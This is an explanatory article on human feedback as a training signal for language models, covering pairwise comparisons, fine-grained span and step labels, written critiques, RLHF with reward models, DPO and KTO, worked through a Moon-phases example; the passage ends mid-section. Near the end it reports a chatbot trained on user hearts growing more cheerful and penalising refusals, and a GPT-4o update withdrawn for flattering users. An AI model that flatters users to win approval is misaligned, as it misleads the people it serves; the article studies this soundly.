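# Binary, fine-grained and natural-language human feedback as training signals for language models

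## What human feedback is and how it trains a language model

Human feedback consists of people's judgments about text a language model has written. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, which lets it answer a question (the prompt) by building a reply (the response) piece by piece. Developers collect people's judgments of responses and adjust the model so that the kinds of responses people liked become more probable. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, this way in 2022, and chatbot makers have used versions of the method since.

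Annotators, the people who judge a model's responses, can give feedback in more or less detail. *Binary feedback* is a choice between two outcomes, such as which of two responses is better or whether a single response is good or bad. *Fine-grained feedback* consists of scores for separate qualities of a response, or marks on particular parts of it. *Natural-language feedback* is a written comment or correction. More detailed feedback carries more information, but it takes more work to produce, and the training procedure needs a way to use it. Most researchers treat the three types as complements and disagree about which one annotators should spend additional time on.

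### Why quality resists a formula

A newly built model has learned only to continue text, mostly text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To train for the second aim directly, a developer would want a formula that scores the quality of a response. A program can do this for some tasks, by running code against tests or checking the final number in a calculation, but not for most writing.

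Researchers did try. The older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference text. To see what goes wrong, take the question of why the Moon has phases, and this response to it:

1. The Sun always lights one half of the Moon.
2. As the Moon circles the Earth, we see more or less of that lit half.
3. The whole cycle, from one new moon to the next, takes about 14 days.
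4. So the amount of the lit half that we see changes as the Moon goes round the Earth.

Sentence 3 is false (the cycle takes about 29.5 days) and sentence 4 repeats sentence 2. A word-overlap metric will rate sentence 3 nearly perfect against a reference with the right figure, because only the number differs. The same metric will give a lower score to a correct paraphrase that says "a little over four weeks". *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, attributes the problem to the many ways of wording the same meaning. It adds that such metrics often correlate poorly with human judgment, especially once developers train a model to score well on them.

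People do better, at least when they know the subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, calls preference data a proxy for a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) that nobody knows how to write. Its core intuition is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. That is plausible for the Moon answer as a whole but less so for sentence 3, because readers who have never counted the days between new moons will miss its error.

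### The three families and their main forms

*Bridging the Gap* offers a compact definition. A feedback function *h* takes a prompt *x* and one or more responses, and returns some feedback *f*:

$$h(x, y_1, \dots, y_n) = f$$

The families differ in what *f* can be. In binary feedback, *f* takes one of two values. In a *pairwise comparison*, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the annotator sees one response and accepts or rejects it. A comparison only judges the responses relative to each other, so both may be wrong, as Lambert notes, and the model can still learn from the choice.

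In fine-grained feedback, *f* is a list of numbers or labels. One form is a rating for each of several qualities, such as correctness, coherence and complexity. Another is a label on a marked span of text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators highlight faulty passages and name the fault. The amount of text they marked depended on the type of fault: parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, whole sentences for false or unverifiable facts, and the entire response for missing information. A third form is a label for each step of a model's reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had annotators label each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral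 (ambiguous). The resulting dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Feedback on each step, as opposed to the final result, is called *process supervision*.

For natural-language feedback, *f* is text. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (August 2026), a survey, divides it into descriptive feedback, which comments on a response, and prescriptive feedback, which supplies a better one. A comment on what is wrong or right with a response is usually called a *critique*. Prescriptive feedback may be an edit, which changes a few words, or a complete rewrite. A *revision* is a response that a person or a model has rewritten based on a critique. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of feedback at scale in *HelpSteer3*. Annotators wrote critiques of 50 to 250 words, and a separate pool of annotators then edited the responses based on those critiques.

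### One response judged in every form

Call the four-sentence Moon answer response A, and compare it with response B, which is the single sentence "The Moon has phases because, as it circles the Earth, we see different amounts of its sunlit half." B is true and concise, but doesn't give the length of the cycle. A careful annotator might judge A as follows.

| Form of feedback | What the annotator gives | What it leaves out |
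|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Down | Everything except the verdict |
| Pairwise comparison | B is better than A | How much better, and why |
| Overall score | 3 out of 5 | What cost the two points |
| Ratings by quality | Accuracy 2, concision 3, completeness 5 | Which sentences are at fault |
| Marked spans | "About 14 days": false. Sentence 4: repetition | The right figure, and how much each fault matters |
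| Marked steps | Positive, positive, negative, neutral | What kind of fault each step has |
| Critique | "The cycle takes about 29.5 days, not 14, and the last sentence repeats the second." | A grade for the whole |
| Edit | Changes 14 to 29.5 and deletes sentence 4 | The reasons for the changes |
| Rewrite | A fresh three-sentence answer | Which of its many differences from A matter |

The comparison row doesn't record why the annotator chose B. An annotator who missed the false figure and likes short answers would have produced the same row. A user who only wanted to know the cause of the phases might have given A a thumbs-up and left believing in a 14-day cycle.

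The label for sentence 4, a harmless repetition, depends heavily on the instructions as well as on the family of feedback, and three fine-grained schemes would treat it differently. Under the scheme of Wu and colleagues it counts as an error, and annotators need not check its facts, because they assess for truth only the passages they have not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Under the labelling guide in *VersaPRM* (2025), a project on scoring reasoning steps across many subjects, it would get "OK", the grade below "GOOD", which is used for steps that are correct but redundant. Lightman and colleagues supervised each solution only up to its first incorrect step, so sentence 4, which comes after the false one, would get no label.

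Missing feedback is generally hard to interpret. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) did not ask annotators to mark every good and bad feature of a response, and they warn that an annotator may well agree with marks that only another annotator made. An unmarked sentence may be fine, or the annotator may have had other things to complain about. A critique that mentions the 14 days but not the repetition is ambiguous in the same way.

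### Where the borders blur

The families of feedback overlap, and developers routinely convert one kind into another. An annotator who ranks *K* responses also picks a winner in each of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs among them. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine responses, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons while the annotator read the prompt only once.

An overall score falls between binary and fine-grained feedback because it has more than two levels but doesn't rate a response's qualities separately or identify specific parts of it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, treat good-or-bad labels as rating scales with two points. Comparisons can also record degrees of preference. Anthropic's early annotators compared two responses on an eight-point scale, although Lambert reports that the developers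 reduced these ratings to better-or-worse before training on them.

An edit implies a comparison, since whoever made it presumably thinks the new version is better than the old one, and Jiang and colleagues class editing as a special case of pairwise comparison. A written comment may also contain a score. Every critique in HelpSteer3 had to begin by rating the response on a five-point scale, as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful.

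The dataset of CH-Wang and colleagues combines all three families of feedback. Annotators highlighted spans they liked or disliked and gave reasons, mostly by ticking boxes from a prepared list. A language model then repaired the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. For the Moon answer, this would yield a first revision with the right number of days and a second that also drops sentence 4. Each version is better than the one before it, so the chain gives two pairwise comparisons for training. The 277 annotated responses yielded 1,303 such pairs.

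The feedback people provide can therefore differ from the signal the training procedure receives. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) arranges training methods along a "compression spectrum", from those that keep a critique whole to those that reduce a verbal judgment to a single number. Much of the field works near the compressed end. According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, one of the field's mismatches is that developers collect critiques or marks on individual steps, then reduce them to one score or one pair, losing information the annotators supplied.

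### How judgments become training

The standard way of using such judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever gets higher numbers. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Later work follows or varies the pattern set by InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 as follows.

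The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that annotators wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The later stages then started from a model that already behaved roughly like an assistant.

Next, annotators ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. They could not rank every response the policy would later produce, so the researchers trained a *reward model* on the rankings. This is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the *scalar reward*. Training pushes the reward of the preferred response above that of the rejected one, using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Because only differences matter, adding ten to every reward would change no prediction, and the researchers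 shifted the scale so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, for which there are no human labels, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy. In its common form the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

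Here *x* is a prompt from the collection *D*, *y* is a response that the policy π writes to it, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and responses. The reward model's score is *r*(*x*, *y*). The fraction is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π<sub>ref</sub>, the model before reinforcement learning. When the policy makes a response more probable than it was under π<sub>ref</sub>, the logarithm is positive and the formula reduces the reward by an amount scaled by β.

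Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy is twenty times as likely as the starting model to write a response. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, which reduces a reward of 1.0 to 0.7. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call the penalty the KL penalty.

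Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalised reward in early work on GPT-2 and gave several reasons for it. The penalty keeps some variety in the policy's output. It also keeps that output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since a score for text unlike what the annotators saw may mean very little. Finally, it preserves qualities the annotators weren't asked to judge. Without the penalty, a policy rewarded only for cheerfulness would stop making sense. Ouyang and colleagues added another term in their main models, a bonus for still predicting ordinary text well, after they found that reinforcement learning had worsened results on some standard language tests.

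Developers usually repeat this loop, because the policy's responses change during training and old judgments fit them less well. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy that received fresh judgments throughout training with one trained only on judgments of the original model's output. Annotators preferred the first policy's summaries of online posts 71% of the time. For simple matters of style, fresh judgments made no real difference.

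In this outline, the reward model gives the whole response one score. If the Moon answer scores low, its two good sentences are penalised along with the bad ones, and training has to determine over many examples which parts caused the low score, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Fine-grained feedback addresses this by giving separate rewards for separate sentences or faults. With written feedback, the model is often trained instead to imitate the revised response, as in the first stage. Comparisons can also be used without a reward model, as in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs themselves.

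### Who gives the feedback

Much of the published work relies on paid annotators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. HelpSteer3 used more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. They needed relevant qualifications for science and coding tasks and were not allowed to use language models. Annotators usually judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote, so they have to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

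Users are a second source of feedback. Chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a response or occasionally show two responses and ask which is better. Researchers have also inferred judgments from how people react later in a conversation. Unlike paid annotators, users know what they meant by their question. But they may also favour answers that agree with them, and Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

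The third source is a *model judge*, a language model that gives feedback in place of a person. An early example is Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic had a model compare the harmlessness of responses using principles that people had written. A model judge can give feedback in any of the forms in the table at a small fraction of the price of human feedback, and much recent work uses only model judges. CH-Wang and colleagues observe that research on RLHF increasingly replaces human preferences with those of strong models, and Lambert writes that many teams new to the method skip human data entirely. The leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and models.

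## The case for simple verdicts

People often find it easier to choose between two things than to grade either of them. Two annotators who score the four-sentence Moon answer out of five may give it a 3 and a 4 because one is a stricter marker, but they could still agree that the one-sentence answer is better. Annotators who only pick the better answer don't need to share a scale, explain what is wrong with the other one, or be able to write a good answer themselves.

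Developers can also collect simple verdicts in large numbers, because judging something short takes seconds. Single verdicts are often wrong, but random errors tend to cancel out over a large collection. Supporters accept that a verdict omits its reason, but expect the reason to emerge from the pattern of many verdicts. If annotators keep rejecting answers with false figures, a reward model that detects false figures will predict their choices better.

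### From backflips to InstructGPT

The early evidence came from simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or reduce to a formula. Reinforcement learning took hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could watch and reward, so they trained a reward model on a small number of human verdicts and used its predictions as the reward.

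A contractor saw two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. Each verdict took three to five seconds on average. The policy kept training while new verdicts came in, and the researchers mostly asked about pairs for which several versions of the reward model made different predictions.

With 700 verdicts per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had access to the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 human verdicts per game, the policies improved on most of them. On the racing game Enduro, they beat ordinary reinforcement learning because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, they never got past the first level, possibly because the short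 clips were confusing.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward formula existed, from 900 verdicts that the researchers themselves gave in less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 verdicts on a game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested which of the two a model learns from better, using a program that knew the true reward to supply either comparisons or exact scores for the clips. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in size, and neither was consistently better on the games. Because a program gave all the feedback, this test doesn't show whether people are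 more consistent when they compare.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, with disappointing results for summaries. Their annotators liked summaries that copied from the source, so the policy learned to copy, but the researchers thought much less of the output. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) blamed this result on the gap between what researchers wanted and what annotators judged, and put much of their effort into closing it.

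The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Annotators first received paid training, which sometimes included immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading each post, they wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The reward model was trained only on which summary they preferred. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

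Stiennon and colleagues measured how often annotators preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on annotators' comparisons, won 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries won 43%. Part of the gap arose because the comparison-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter version's win rate by about five points, to roughly 65%. The comparison-trained models also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

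The training data took thousands of hours of annotators' time, and the researchers say the expense kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries as a baseline. The experiment therefore shows that training on comparisons works better than imitating Reddit users' summaries, but not that it works better than spending the same money on expert-written ones.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Annotators preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and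 GPT-3 in 41%.

Some of this improvement came from the human-written answers that the model imitated first. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators' preference for the model's answers rose at each stage, first with a better prompt, then with imitation, and then with training on comparisons. To check whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of its own annotators, they divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators it had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group.

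Collecting the verdicts as rankings saved annotators' time. But comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, so the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses provide less information than 36 separate ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, memorising its examples and predicting new verdicts less well. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

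### How verdicts become rewards

All three projects turned verdicts into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response has a positive strength *s*, and that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. For the Moon answers A and B:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{s_B}{s_A + s_B}$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". A reward model can output any number, including a negative one, so we write each strength as *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of B gives

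$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If B's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

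Training then looks for the rewards that make the collected verdicts as probable as possible. The usual way to do this is to minimise the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *y*<sub>*w*</sub> is the response that won the comparison and *y*<sub>*l*</sub> is the one that lost. Suppose the reward model currently scores B 1 point higher than A, which gives B a 0.73 probability of winning. An annotator who picks B adds 0.31 to the loss, the negative logarithm of 0.73. An annotator who picks A adds 1.31, the negative logarithm of 0.27. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model had given to the opposite verdict. A vote for B therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and a vote for A narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73.

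Noisy verdicts average into a usable signal. If 73 of 100 annotators choose B, the gap between the two responses' scores settles at about 1, where the upward and downward pushes on it balance (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73). The size of the gap depends on how often annotators disagree, so none of them has to state how much better B is. If all 100 had chosen B, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the data would set no limit on it.

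Developers rarely collect 100 verdicts on one pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one and relied on the reward model to average over similar pairs. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they still preferred to cover more pairs. Their attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Verdicts that annotators had marked as uncertain were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and excluding the less reliable annotators didn't help.

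The returns diminish, however. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 (three doublings) gained only about three points.

There is also some evidence that a reward model can learn the reasons behind simple verdicts from the pattern of those verdicts. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, reversing who did what to whom, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, although it had not been explicitly trained to check roles.

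The same experiment showed that the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary but also shortened it, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Averaging verdicts cancels random errors but not shared ones. If most annotators overlook the 14-day cycle and like a fuller answer, collecting more verdicts will only make it look more certain that A is better than B.

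The Bradley–Terry model makes two further assumptions that real verdicts can violate. The first is that mistakes all but disappear as the gap between two responses grows. Christiano and colleagues thought people make some errors however obvious the choice, so they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. The second is that a single number can represent a response's quality for everyone. A split of 73 to 27 may mean that everybody found the choice fairly hard, or that 73 people wanted brevity and 27 wanted detail. The model fits the same gap in either case.

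### Only differences within a prompt count

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If two poems written for another prompt have rewards of −5 and −3, the verdicts support ranking the second poem above the first, but not ranking answer B, with a reward of 1, above either poem.

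This is mostly harmless for training the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds because the policy only chooses a response to the prompt it is given.

The verdicts lack a zero point, a reward above which a response is good enough to show to a user. OpenAI shifts the reward scale so that human-written answers average zero, but this doesn't supply a zero point, because it moves all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the offsets between prompts undetermined.

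### Training without a reward model

The InstructGPT recipe requires a developer to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it, which is slow and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues' method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the policy directly on the pairs. It starts from the same goal of maximising the average reward minus the KL penalty.

The first step is to find the policy that does best on a single prompt. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) − *r*/β. Now define a new policy π\*, which multiplies the original probability of each response by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, and divides by whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one:

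$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). The policy does not affect *Z*(*x*), and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*.

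Suppose A and B were the only possible responses, the original model wrote each half the time, and β is 1. With rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, the weights are 0.5 and 1.36, and *Z* is their sum, 1.86. Dividing each weight by *Z* gives the best policy, which writes A 27% of the time and B 73%. For a real language model, *Z* is a sum over every text the model could write, which is far too many to add up.

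The second step avoids the sum. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula for π\* gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log *Z*(*x*), and it disappears in the subtraction. Now put the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of π\*, and write ρ(*y*) for the ratio π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>, which is how many times as probable a response has become. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

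$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} \right)\right]$$

A language model can compute the probabilities in both ratios for a given text. The policy also serves as the reward model, because β times the logarithm of the factor by which it has raised a response's probability acts as that response's reward.

The normalising term cancels only when the reward for one response is subtracted from the reward for another response to the same prompt, so at least two responses are needed. Rafailov and colleagues show that the term also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses. It does not cancel for a single response with a thumbs-up, because there is no second reward to subtract.

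At the start of DPO training, the policy is identical to the original model, so all the ratios are 1, the implied gap is 0 and each response has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes B twenty times as probable and A one twentieth as probable. The implied rewards are then 0.3 and −0.3, and the gap of 0.6 gives B a 65% chance. To reach a gap of 1, training must multiply the odds of B over A by *e*<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000. A modest change per token can achieve this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Making each of B's roughly twenty tokens 1.65 times as probable would be enough.

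Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the implied rewards rank the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, so it also falls if both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more.

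In the DPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with PPO. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. The models had at most six billion parameters, so the results don't show which method is better for large models, but they show that a developer can get most of the benefit of RLHF from a fixed set of preference pairs and a fairly simple training program.

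### Learning from a single thumb

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, but DPO needs a pair of responses to compare. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for such single labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people evaluate risky outcomes. According to that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.

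KTO also measures a response by how much more probable the policy has made it, *r*<sub>θ</sub> = log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>). Since there is no second response to subtract, it subtracts a reference point *z*<sub>0</sub>, the KL divergence between the policy and the original model (the average of the same logarithm over the policy's own responses). The value of a response is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

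Training maximises the average value. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> determine how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and both are normally 1.

The reference point serves the same purpose as the second response in DPO. For the best policy, the logarithm for any response equals *r*/β − log *Z*(*x*), where *r* is the true reward. Its average over the policy's responses to the same prompt contains the same log *Z*(*x*), so subtracting the average cancels that term. The difference depends only on how far the response's reward is above or below the policy's average for that prompt, so a thumbs-up works like a preference for the response over the policy's typical one.

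Suppose β is 0.1, the policy has made a response twenty times as probable, and *z*<sub>0</sub> is 1. The natural log of 20 is about 3, so the difference is 3 − 1 = 2, and the value is σ(0.2), or 0.55, if the user liked the response and 0.45 if not. The policy can't improve its score by making liked responses more probable through a crude change that affects all its output, because *z*<sub>0</sub> would rise too. To improve, it has to learn what distinguishes the liked responses from the rest.

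In practice the cancellation is only approximate. Computing *z*<sub>0</sub> properly would mean generating many responses at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take a small batch of examples, match each prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the logarithms and replace a negative result with zero. They use this one number for the whole batch. When they removed the reference point, scores fell by 4.0 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 points on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, but were still higher than DPO's on both.

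The full version of KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. KTO also tolerated a large imbalance between good and bad examples. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and increased the weight of the rest to compensate.

These results surprised the researchers, who had expected single labels to be a weaker signal that developers could offset with more data. One explanation they offer is that σ is nearly flat at both ends, so an example that conflicts sharply with what the policy has already learned has almost no effect. This helps when the label is a mistake, but it also keeps the policy from learning examples that are correct but hard. They conclude that DPO should be better for clean, consistent comparisons and KTO for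 noisy or contradictory ones.

Most of this evidence comes from existing preference pairs rather than real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers labelled the winner of each pair good and the loser bad, an assumption they call naive, since both responses may be good or both bad. To check whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs, they kept only one response per prompt from a set of conversations, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting model beat the reference answers about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO model trained on all the pairs. With error margins of nearly four points, that is closer to a tie than a win, but it is still a good result for such simple feedback.

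### Comparisons and user verdicts today

Research published in 2026 still treats pairwise comparisons as the default. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) presents them, with Bradley–Terry labels, as the standard RLHF procedure and looks for better ways to choose the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes DPO as one of the most widely used methods for training on preferences. Even *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which studies learning from written critiques, uses only pairwise data for training. KTO also has uses beyond learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

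Developers also use comparisons to evaluate finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, reports wins, losses and ties. On 196 easy factual questions, letting the model run its own searches beat a simpler search method 110 times, lost 43 times and tied 43 times.

Meta used both comparisons and user verdicts to train a model for its chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and combined three reward models. One scored helpfulness and another safety, both trained on pairs of responses that paid annotators had compared. The third predicted whether a user would give the response a "Love" reaction, a heart that people can add to a message.

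Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, oversampled the messages with hearts until they made up 10% of the data, and labelled every message without one as a zero. This label is crude because most people who are happy with an answer don't react to it. Even so, across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried the model. Han and colleagues therefore recommend checking the score before releasing a new version, alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

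They then trained three versions of the model that differed only in the weight of the Love reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% when Love had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% when it had a weight of 0.3.

The scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat in return, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change in the answers was a more cheerful tone. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the Love model tended to penalise refusals, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make the model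 flatter them. Meta still gave most of the weight to paid annotators' comparisons, and Han and colleagues judged that the version with the smaller Love reward struck the better balance.

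## The case for fine-grained feedback on parts and qualities of an answer

An annotator who rejects the four-sentence Moon answer because of its 14-day cycle knows that sentence 3 contains a factual error, but a thumbs-down records neither the location nor the type of the error. A reward model may eventually infer both from thousands of other judgments, but supporters of fine-grained feedback see little point in relying on that inference when the annotator could have marked both in a few seconds.

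Guessing which parts of an answer led to a low score gets harder as answers get longer. If three sentences in a forty-sentence report are false, a low score for the whole report is consistent with any of 9,880 possible sets of three. Overall judgments of long answers are also less reliable, because one answer is seldom better than another in every respect. Careful annotators may disagree about whether a false date is worse than a missing explanation, but they would more easily agree on whether the date is false.

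### Separate rewards for separate faults

Wu and colleagues built these ideas into a method called Fine-Grained RLHF and tried it on two tasks. In one, GPT-2 had to continue sentences from the web that tend to provoke toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a program trained on millions of human judgments, which scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. One version of the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the score. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity *T* that the sentence had caused:

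$$r_j = T(y_1 \dots y_{j-1}) - T(y_1 \dots y_j)$$

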